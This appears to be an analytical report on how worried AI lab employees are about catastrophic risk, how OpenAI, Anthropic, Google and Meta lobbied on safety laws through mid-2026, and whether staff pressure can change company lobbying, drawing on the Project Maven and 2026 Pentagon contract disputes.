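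Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but the two companies have about 16,000 employees between them on LinkedIn, and some of the sources may not have worked at either. "Many" could mean a hundred people or several thousand. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who aren't worried. Believing a model is unsafe to release is a more limited view than believing AI may kill everyone. For example, an employee might object only because the model would be too useful to hackers.

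Still, the accounts agree with one another and come from more than one company and more than one newsroom. Together, they would be hard to explain if only a handful of safety researchers were privately concerned.

### Are senior people more worried?

Many prominent researchers signed the petition, which offers some support for Samuel Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority, though the organisers seem to have sought them out.

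If Marks is right, one possible reason is that senior people know more about what is coming. Another is that they joined when Anthropic was a small company that attracted people already worried about AI. Shibu gave its workforce as 3,000 in 2025, and LinkedIn showed 5,567 by late July 2026, so a large share of the staff may be recent arrivals. A source told Axios that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Senior staff could therefore be more worried than their newer colleagues even if they had learned nothing that frightened them.

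Several of Mills's sources, however, said that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks are, and employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers rather than management. Executives may also be just as frightened, and staff may be judging them by what the companies do.

### The charge of marketing

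Some critics dismiss the warnings as advertising and also see them as a way for large companies to get rules that hurt smaller ones. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from years of covering corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

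Sacks made his charge against a founder, and it is harder to sustain against ordinary staff. A marketing department is unlikely to have asked Evan Hubinger to announce, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the labs were "in full panic" about public hostility even before the September warnings. Those warnings led members of Congress to demand regulation. The private messages are even better evidence of what staff believe, because employees who tell each other in an encrypted chat that they are frightened have no outside audience to market to.

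The marketing explanation is more plausible for the petition, because its signers said AI was about to become much more powerful but didn't accuse any company of wrongdoing. Many signers also own shares in their employers. None of this makes them insincere, but they gave up much less by signing than Coxon did by resigning.

Employees also reply that they see things the public can't. VandeHei and Allen point out that the labs work with new models weeks before releasing them, and see early training data on later ones months in advance. Events have since confirmed this as far as capability goes. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Early access is a good reason to believe staff when they say that progress is fast, but a weaker reason to accept their odds of extinction, which depend on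 how future systems will behave and how governments will respond.

Some critics accept that staff believe their warnings but object to how the companies act. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* criticized the two labs for warning of danger and then releasing bigger models and preparing to sell shares. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned, but argued that by building AI anyway they make it acceptable for anyone to do so.

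### Employees who see it differently

Few current lab employees have publicly argued that the catastrophic view is wrong. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI researcher until he left in late 2025, spent years dismissing the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed the petition while expecting "a thousand beautiful futures" with superintelligent AI and promising to fight any permanent pause, but still thought coordination could reduce unlikely but terrible outcomes. Coxon said that many at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, which suggests that indifference may be more common there than disagreement.

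Most of the prominent sceptics work outside these companies. Olson argues in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that it makes more sense to worry about cybersecurity, privacy and people's ability to think and act for themselves than about extinction, whose likelihood is so uncertain. She cites Amjad Masad, head of the coding company Replit, who doubts that self-improving AI will take off as fast as the labs expect. She also cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who once compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

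Some lab staff probably agree with them. The engineers Anthropic interviewed in 2025 raised worries about their skills and jobs, but the company had asked about work, so their answers don't show how they would rank those worries against extinction. An employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little to gain by saying so, especially at a company whose chief executive has signed a petition about it, and journalists are unlikely to ask. More than 90% of Anthropic's staff did not sign on the first day, and nobody knows how many of them think the danger is exaggerated.

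## What did the companies ask governments for before the summer of 2026?

By June 2026, the month before the staff petition appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported laws on catastrophic risk. OpenAI had changed its position recently. As late as October 2025, it had asked the federal government to protect cooperative companies from state safety laws and rely on voluntary testing instead. Anthropic's position had changed less, and Google and Meta had mostly argued against state rules. The petition can't have persuaded a company to support something it already supported, so any effect staff had should be judged against these earlier positions.

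### OpenAI's public appeals and its first lobbying

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders asked for strict regulation. Sam Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, and he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, wrote that superintelligence would eventually need an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, citing documents it obtained from the European Commission. In 2022, the company told officials that the law should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a category that carries heavy obligations. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he withdrew the remark within days.

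These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the leaders wanted controls on future systems and the lobbying concerned products the company already sold. But the rules OpenAI resisted were close to becoming law and would have cost it money, while nobody had drafted the rules it called for. OpenAI later accepted some European oversight, and it describes itself as the first US company to sign the code of practice that accompanies the Act.

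### Trading voluntary tests for pre-emption

In March 2025, when the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy, OpenAI asked for pre-emption, meaning a federal law that would stop US states from passing or enforcing their own AI rules. State legislatures had 741 AI bills pending at the time, according to a think tank's count in Fortune (2025).

OpenAI proposed that developers who volunteered their models for review by the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, should receive "liability protections" in return, including pre-emption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Chris Lehane said in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) that companies that took part would not "have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse than a federal system.

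Under this exchange, states would have given up the power to make binding rules, and the public would have received only voluntary reviews from a weakened federal institute. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's framework would not set any rules and that the Trump administration had already gutted the institute through mass firings.

OpenAI made much the same request in an October 27, 2025 letter to the White House's science and technology office. By then the government had turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lehane (2025) asked the administration to work with Congress to pre-empt state laws on "frontier model security and safety" for companies that partnered with CAISI. He warned that a patchwork of state rules on national security could slow innovation and weaken America's lead, but he welcomed state experiments on child safety, education and job training.

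Much of the letter is about electricity. OpenAI wanted the US to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, and it asked for faster permits, tax credits and a strategic reserve of raw materials. On safety, its main requests would have made testing easier or limited regulation:

- general permission to share sensitive safety work, for example on chemical and biological weapons, with vetted staff without export licences
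- a well-funded CAISI to test models, compare foreign systems with American ones and act as the government's "front door" for AI companies
- an exemption from freedom of information law for sensitive technical data that companies chose to share
- flexible federal rules that expire unless renewed and protect companies that follow recognised standards
- help from CAISI in guarding against "burdensome international regulations"

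Some of these requests would probably improve safety. Researchers, for example, need legal cover to test whether a model can help build a weapon. But the letter's section on frontier systems does not mention losing control of AI, although Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York were writing AI laws while OpenAI was asking the federal government to override state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. They mostly don't create new legal liability or impose very large fines.

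OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 while the legislature was considering it. In a letter of August 12, 2025, it asked Newsom to count a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so the change would have left it with few new duties. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. By then, her office had brought the text close to California's and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

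In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (May 2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group that campaigned for SB 53, says OpenAI consistently tried to weaken the California bill and succeeded in weakening the New York one, mainly by pressing Hochul to copy California. OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin over his work on SB 53, so he is not a neutral witness. But Lehane also told Politico that OpenAI had been particularly successful with the two governors, who worried that their states could lose a share of the AI economy if the law was too strict.

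A spokesperson for Newsom said it was false to suggest that any one party had engineered his decisions, and called the suggestion "a slap in the face" to the people who wrote the law. Hochul's office did not respond. Axios also credits OpenAI with influencing both laws. Outsiders can't tell which clauses the company changed without seeing its private messages to the governors, but it clearly preferred what they signed to what the bills' strongest supporters wanted.

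### OpenAI's position in June 2026

Lehane came to call his approach "reverse federalism". If enough large states passed nearly identical laws, they would create a national standard without Congress. He modelled it on the technology industry's campaign for matching state privacy laws. Privacy advocates saw those laws as a gift to the industry, particularly because they stopped people from suing over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong safety rules, partly to reverse growing public opposition to AI.

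On June 2, 2026, the company published a blueprint for a federal law that would write the state measures into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Its public policy agenda followed a day later. In it, OpenAI supports SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, an Illinois bill that added compulsory audits. It also wants Congress to:

- require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models
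- have CAISI set up a system of independent assessors
- give priority to monitoring progress towards recursive self-improvement
- pre-empt state laws on the same frontier safety risks once this framework is in place

The new terms are much better for the public than those of October 2025. Federal evaluation would be mandatory, and states would lose their powers only after Congress had passed a replacement. OpenAI also suggested that policymakers start considering incident reporting, international governance bodies and plans for containing dangerous models.

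OpenAI may have made this change largely because its earlier strategy had failed. Gizmodo noted that Congress had repeatedly rejected a ten-year ban on state AI rules. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but by late April agencies had missed several of its deadlines, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Lehane told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate in any case, so the only question was how. Even Calvin was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois, which he called a "deliberate reset", perhaps made after the company realised that its earlier methods weren't working.

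OpenAI had accepted mandatory testing and government monitoring of automated AI research almost two months before lab employees published their petition. Showing that the petition changed OpenAI's lobbying would require finding a later request that goes further.

### Anthropic

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Washington to agree on one. Anthropic did not publicly support New York's RAISE Act until Hochul signed a narrower version. In June 2025 Jack Clark, the company's policy chief, had complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies.

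In June 2025, when Congress was considering the ten-year ban on state AI laws, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times that it was far too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. He did not object to federal law replacing state law if the federal law was adequate. OpenAI was asking at the time for pre-emption that required only voluntary cooperation from companies. A year later, OpenAI's stated position was fairly similar to Anthropic's.

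Anthropic has also put far more money than OpenAI into election politics. On February 12, 2026, it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, an advocacy group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. The company said it wanted "flexible regulation" that would preserve the technology's benefits (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). The group's main opponent was Leading the Future, which planned to spend $125 million that year on candidates who prefer lighter regulation. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) described the donation as evidence of a bitter rift in the industry.

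Anthropic set up a more conventional political fund in April. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that AnthroPAC would give to candidates from both parties, using voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee. Employees who contribute are giving to a fund that carries their employer's name rather than donating in a personal capacity.

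Anthropic's $20 million donation is the best evidence that it meant its public support for regulation. The donation was more than five times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, and it funded a fight against other parts of the industry. It could also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, because a company with a large safety team may find safety rules cheaper to follow than its rivals do. This doesn't make the donation insincere, but the donation isn't proof that fear of catastrophe was the only motive.

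### Google and Meta

In March 2025, Google answered the same White House consultation as OpenAI and also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed state AI regulation, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would make compliance difficult. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the European code of practice that OpenAI had accepted.

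Meta launched two state-level super PACs in early 2026, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*. By May, groups backed by Meta and Google had together spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature, Politico reported. Both companies have many interests in California besides AI safety, so the spending doesn't show where they stand on catastrophic risk.

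The same is true of much of Meta's work in Washington. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) accuses the company of trying to amend the Kids Online Safety Act to shield the industry from lawsuits over child safety and privacy. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics. If its account is right, Meta was trying to reduce its legal exposure, but mainly for harms from social media.

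### What the lobbying figures show

Companies' federal filings are the best record of their lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI reportedly spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, and the quarterly figures support both totals. Anthropic (2026) disclosed $1.56 million for the first quarter and, by Issue One's count, $1.97 million for the second, which add up exactly to its reported total. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put OpenAI's first quarter at $1 million, and Issue One put its second at $1.2 million.

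The table adds third-quarter figures from Infobae for the two labs and from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) for Meta. The first-quarter figures for Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, come from a list by the campaign group Tech Oversight.

| Federal lobbying in 2026, $ million | January–March | April–June | First half | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
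| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.53 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 3.53 | 2.11 |
| Meta | 7.1 | about 6.0 | about 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.4 | less than Meta |

Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown especially fast. It spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, the year it first registered, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). It spent more in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, when its quarterly filings, collected by Legilist, totaled $3.13 million. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent about twice as much as in the same quarter of 2025. OpenAI's spending rose by about two-thirds over the same period, from the $920,000 that Legis1 reported for the third quarter of 2025. Meta still spent about five times as much as OpenAI over the first nine months of 2026.

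Anthropic outspent OpenAI in every quarter of 2026, even though it had supported state safety laws earlier and more openly. Ranking the two companies by spending would therefore give the wrong order for their resistance to regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, did not account for Anthropic's donation to Public First Action when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO also notes that some companies favour more oversight.

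The filings also cover many subjects that have little to do with catastrophe. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists 15 bills, including measures on chip exports, children's online safety, military AI and the effect of AI on jobs. It also lists health care, energy and the Defense Department's rules on its use of AI. A few entries, such as "Artificial Intelligence Oversight", are broad enough to include catastrophic risk, but companies do not have to divide their spending by subject on the form.

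The companies probably increased their lobbying partly to defend themselves. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon early in 2026, and in June the government halted the launch of the company's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, lists federal rules on releasing new models among the main subjects of the companies' lobbying. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the companies were lobbying as much to deter regulation as to win government support.

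Federal totals also leave out state lobbying. The companies lobbied in Sacramento on SB 53 and in Albany on the RAISE Act, the most important American laws on catastrophic risk before the summer of 2026. Any money they spent there to weaken these laws would not appear in their federal filings.

### Do the requests match the risk?

Public Citizen, a consumer group that analysed five years of lobbying data, argues in *Generative Influence* that regulating a "potentially extinction-inducing technology" should be an easy decision, yet Congress had not meaningfully done so by early 2026. Critics of the labs go further and call the companies hypocrites for warning of disaster while lobbying against the rules that might prevent it, a charge that fits some companies better than others.

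The gap between what leaders called for in public and what lobbyists requested was widest at OpenAI, at least until 2026. Its leaders had called for licences and international inspectors, and its lobbyists then asked for relief from state laws that required much less. OpenAI narrowed the gap in its June 2026 agenda, where it names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as national security risks and says it wants the government to watch for recursive self-improvement. But the agenda would not let officials block a model that failed its evaluation, as a licensing system would have.

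Anthropic's lobbying was more consistent with its warnings, but its requests were small compared with the danger it described. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The laws Anthropic supported would make companies disclose their safety plans and report accidents, but would not stop Anthropic or anyone else from building a model that it considered dangerous. The company could reasonably answer that legislators were willing to pass these laws, and that a government needs information before it can do anything stricter.

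Meta, which spent the most on lobbying, had promised the least. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", but he did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction or campaign for licensing. Meta may be wrong about the risk, but it is harder to accuse of hypocrisy. Google is harder to classify, because the head of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement while the parent company asked the federal government to override state rules on frontier models.

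### The companies' replies

The companies most often say that they object to a patchwork of state laws rather than to regulation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* argues that hundreds of state bills could leave a company facing 50 sets of standards and 50 agencies to report to, which would raise costs and discourage investment. It adds that California could end up setting policy for the whole country because so many AI companies are based there.

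This is a good argument for one national law. Extinction would affect every state, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons experts that no state can match. But the argument does not justify overriding state laws before Congress has written a replacement, as OpenAI's 2025 proposals would have done. The count of 741 bills is also misleading, since many dealt with subjects such as discrimination and deepfakes, and most bills never pass. By the summer of 2026, three states had advanced frontier safety legislation, and Lehane was counting on its similarity from state to state.

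The second reply is competition with China. Lehane warned the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the US only 51, and argued that state rules could put America's lead at further risk. The electricity gap is real, but he attributed it to slow permits, crowded grid queues and equipment shortages, which a law requiring OpenAI to publish a safety plan does not affect.

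The argument is stronger against a licensing system or a pause, which could hold back American models while Chinese companies kept working. But it supports an agreement that includes China at least as well as it supports leaving American companies alone. Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the rivalry with China and supports stricter controls on chip exports, which would slow Chinese developers without slowing Anthropic.

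The companies also say that some bills are badly written. The Bloomberg Government article criticises SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024, for making developers liable under vague and undeveloped testing standards. A company that fears catastrophe can sensibly oppose a law that would not prevent one. The objection is more convincing when the company then supports a clearer bill with the same purpose. Anthropic did so with California's SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI waited until SB 53 was law, then supported a stronger bill in Illinois.

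## Why might staff opinion change a company's lobbying, and how could one tell?

Political setbacks explain much of OpenAI's move from voluntary to mandatory testing, but its staff may also have contributed. Researchers have no vote on lobbying, but they can make a position harder to maintain by leaving, complaining to management, or contradicting the company's lobbyists in front of legislators. A company's lobbying can also match its employees' fears without any pressure from them, if it hired people who already shared its leaders' views.

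### The threat to leave

An employee's bargaining power depends on how much the company and the employee would each lose if the employee left. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) found that AI researchers had strong bargaining power. Companies could not easily replace them, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2019 that there were too few of them to meet demand, so "researchers individually have a lot of power".

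A threat to quit can change a company's lobbying only if staff know what the company is asking for and object strongly enough to leave. They also need somewhere better to go, since a researcher gains little by moving to a rival that lobbies for the same thing. Finally, executives must believe that a different position would keep people the company needs.

OpenAI's employees showed how powerful such a threat can be after the board fired Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft had offered them jobs. *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) reported that the head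 of Salesforce promised to match the pay of any researcher who left. The directors could legally choose a chief executive, but they risked losing almost all of the company's staff. Altman was back by November 22.

Like the staff, investors were trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft signalled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Employees also had money at stake. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal had endangered a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion.

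OpenAI employees' threat to leave for Microsoft may have been partly a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which relays reporting by Business Insider, described staff as reluctant to work for Microsoft. Wccftech added that Microsoft's offer was only verbal and that some employees had felt pressured to sign the letter. Both accounts are second-hand, but if they are right, the directors gave in to a threat that many signers did not want to carry out.

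A campaign for stricter regulation would lack most of these advantages. In 2023, investors wanted the same outcome as staff, and that outcome protected the value of everyone's shares, whereas a safety law might reduce that value. Nearly all staff also supported the 2023 demand, while only a small fraction of OpenAI's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, and the signatories did not threaten to leave.

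### Complaint and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and trying to change things from within "voice". Loyalty makes people try voice first. Managers have the most reason to listen to an employee who would rather stay but might leave. Many lab employees probably fit that description, because they care about their company's stated mission and could find work elsewhere.

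Resignations can, however, weaken dissent inside a company, because the people who object most strongly are often the first to leave, and fewer colleagues remain to object to the next decision. When members of OpenAI's safety teams left in 2024, the company lost expertise and its executives had fewer persistent critics to answer.

Employees have changed what companies say about public policy before. Belfield cites a study which found that American companies supported LGBT rights largely because employee groups in highly educated workforces pressed management to take a public stand. This is a closer precedent for lobbying than a dispute over pay. But an AI safety law might require a company to delay a product, while supporting LGBT rights usually doesn't require it to change one.

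Staff can also withhold political donations. The political scientist Zhao Li found in 2018 that employees gave less to their company's political action committee when it supported politicians from the party they opposed. Such committees, including Anthropic's AnthroPAC, depend on voluntary gifts from employees, who can therefore limit what the committees do. Staff cannot limit lobbying in this way, because the company pays lobbyists from its own funds, nor can they limit a super PAC funded by a few very rich donors.

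### Contradicting the lobbyists

When a lobbyist tells a legislator that a bill is unworkable, the legislator often can't judge whether that is true. If an engineer from the same company disagrees, the claim becomes easier to doubt. The company may then lose the argument over the bill, or drop its objection to avoid a public dispute with its own experts.

Belfield describes AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of experts whose recognised knowledge gives them authority on policy. Such groups tend to be most persuasive when an issue is important but uncertain, when they have access to decision-makers, and when they agree among themselves. It also helps to get involved early, before politicians have settled into opposing camps. Belfield expected AI researchers to have less opportunity to influence policy as the terms of the debate became fixed.

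Company employees used this authority in court in March 2026, when more than 30 people from Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a lawsuit against the US government (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They worked for Anthropic's competitors, so a judge had little reason to suspect them of protecting their employers' business. Lab staff who warn of catastrophe have similar credibility on how the models behave, but less on which law would help, because they disagree with each other about that.

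### Hiring people who already agree

Anthropic had the highest rate of petition signers among the three large labs and supported state safety laws earlier than OpenAI. Its staff may have pushed it to do so, but its leaders could also have chosen both the staff and the lobbying position, since they are worried about catastrophic risk themselves and screen job candidates for commitment to the company's mission.

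A company's lobbying could also influence staff opinion by affecting who works there. A company known for fighting safety rules may put off applicants who worry about risk, and its staff will then seem content with its lobbying. Comparing companies at a single moment can't show which influenced the other. Following one company over time is more informative, because it shows whether the company's position changed after its staff objected.

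### What pushes the other way

Investors generally want a company to grow and will resist rules that slow it down. Their influence is likely to increase when a lab such as Anthropic sells shares to the public, because executives then have to explain delays to many more shareholders. A lab that supports a costly rule may also lose business to a rival that doesn't, unless the rule binds both.

Stock also gives staff a reason to stay quiet. An employee who leaves before their shares vest gives them up, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, and one who stays may be reluctant to support a law that lowers the share price. OpenAI employees had a financial reason to fight the board in 2023, but the same kind of wealth could discourage them from speaking out in a fight over regulation.

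Staff may also be getting easier to replace. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a former Google employee who said that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. The most senior researchers are probably at less risk for now. But if AI systems take over research, as many of the petition's signers expect, researchers' threats to leave will have less influence at the same time as the danger they fear becomes more pressing.

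### Project Maven and the years after it

Staff pressure in AI had its best-known success at Google. In March 2018, the public learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April, about 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing it, and several resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October, it withdrew from bidding for a large military cloud contract.

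Belfield uses Maven as one of several examples from 2013 to 2019. In another, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment in November 2018. The walkout helped end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff. Belfield attributes the successes to scarce talent and a strong shared culture. His study shows how staff can win but not how often they do, because he chose prominent cases to illustrate his argument and did not sample failures systematically.

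Google's concession over military work did not last. In February 2025, the company removed the pledge about weapons from its public principles. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems for any lawful purpose, although about 600 employees had signed a letter asking it to refuse. One Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal because the company had never clearly told them. After Maven, Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

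For *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) looked for a longer trend in US newspaper reports of protests and other political acts by Google and Microsoft workers, identifying 153 separate actions from an initial 11,859 articles. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests such as petitions each made up 22% of the actions, and lawsuits 16%. The most common cause was pay, benefits and employment status. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell, though newspapers may have covered fewer of them.

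Abdalla argues that successes have also become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts with clauses that stop them from cancelling under staff pressure. He openly wants workers to win, and a count of newspaper reports can't establish why companies gave in. But Google's behaviour in 2026 fits his account.

A failed protest may still affect later ones. In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) built a data set of activism by tech workers. Using regression analysis, they found that workers were more likely to campaign over their own pay and conditions six months to a year after a campaign on social issues at the same company. The researchers attribute this to campaigning together, which builds solidarity and brings staff into conflict with management. If lab employees behave similarly, a petition could make later organising easier even when it changes nothing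 at first. The study does not measure whether companies change their policies.

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that governments that rely on AI companies for national power have less incentive to restrain them, so she wants more attention to pressure from the people who build the systems. She acknowledges that these workers' resistance seems to have lessened in recent years.

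### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused because it thought the terms would not prevent mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would cut it off from military contractors.

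Employees at Google and OpenAI responded by signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to refuse the same demands. They feared that the Pentagon would tell each company that the others were about to give in, a strategy that the letter said "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that people outside the companies organised the letter, and that almost 400 of its first 450 or so signers worked at Google. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the total later approached 1,000.

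On Friday, February 27, Altman told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. Hours later, the company announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. One current employee told Gold that many colleagues respected Anthropic for standing firm and thought OpenAI had rushed (*Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*). Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote publicly that he didn't think the deal was worth it.

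OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the original contract, which barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". That left a gap, because the government can buy location records, browsing histories and financial data from commercial brokers. Altman approached a senior Pentagon official to rework the text, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). On March 2, he announced new language that ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with "commercially acquired" data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.

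The added text did not satisfy everyone. It had nothing about autonomous weapons, and Jasmine Wang, who works on safety at OpenAI, wanted an independent lawyer to examine it. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's shifting messages had raised more questions about how far it would go for the government. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned that week. She wrote that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026).

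### Why lobbying is harder to contest

Staff who oppose a contract have a specific decision to fight. The contract has a date and a text, and critics can compare one version with the next, as they did with OpenAI's. Customers can also understand what the company has agreed to and switch to a competitor.

Lobbying takes place over many meetings, often about small changes to a bill. Researchers may learn of their employer's position only when a journalist reports it or the company writes a public letter, and by then the legislature may have voted.

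A military contract may need the researchers' cooperation. Belfield treats employees, management and government as parties that must all agree before a lab can do military work, which gives employees something close to a veto. Lobbyists, however, can oppose a bill without any help from researchers, so staff who object to lobbying have to threaten to withdraw from other work and persuade executives that they mean it.

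### Five questions to ask

The table uses OpenAI's contract to show how to test a claim that staff changed a company's behaviour. The last column describes the evidence that would support the same claim about lobbying.

| Question | OpenAI's contract in March 2026 | Good evidence in a lobbying case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the change come after the pressure? | Yes, three days after the deal | A request the company had not made before staff objected |
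| Does it match what staff asked for? | Partly: it covered surveillance but added nothing on weapons | Support for the particular measure staff wanted |
| What reason did the company give? | To make its principles clear | A statement, or better an internal message, that mentions staff |
| What else could explain it? | Criticism from outside and customers leaving | No new law, election, accident or commercial benefit that explains it as well |
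| Did companies without such pressure change too? | No clean comparison; Google's staff protested too, but it accepted weaker limits | No similar change at labs where staff stayed quiet |

Staff probably contributed to OpenAI's amendment, but they may not have been the main cause. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT users were cancelling their accounts and moving to Anthropic's Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's app store. Altman evidently cared what staff thought, since he first posted his explanation of the changes to employees and told them at a meeting the next day that rushing the deal had been a mistake. Google's staff had provided most of the early signatures on the February letter, yet Google accepted weaker limits in April. It faced less public criticism than OpenAI, which suggests that staff pressure works better when customers are angry too, though Google also signed two months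 after OpenAI, when several competitors had already accepted similar terms.

A company's stated reason for changing its lobbying is usually weak evidence of the real reason. Executives have little to gain from announcing that a protest worked, since that would encourage another. They may also credit staff with a decision they had already made for commercial reasons. Private messages, such as those in which people at OpenAI discussed losing researchers, are more useful because their writers were not addressing the public.

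Comparing labs is harder when staff at most of them protest together, as they did in July 2026. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed legislators and executives across the industry, so several companies might have changed their positions that summer even if no employee had signed anything. SpaceX had no prominent signers, so it offers a partial comparison. If it made the same change as OpenAI and Anthropic, a shared cause would be more likely.

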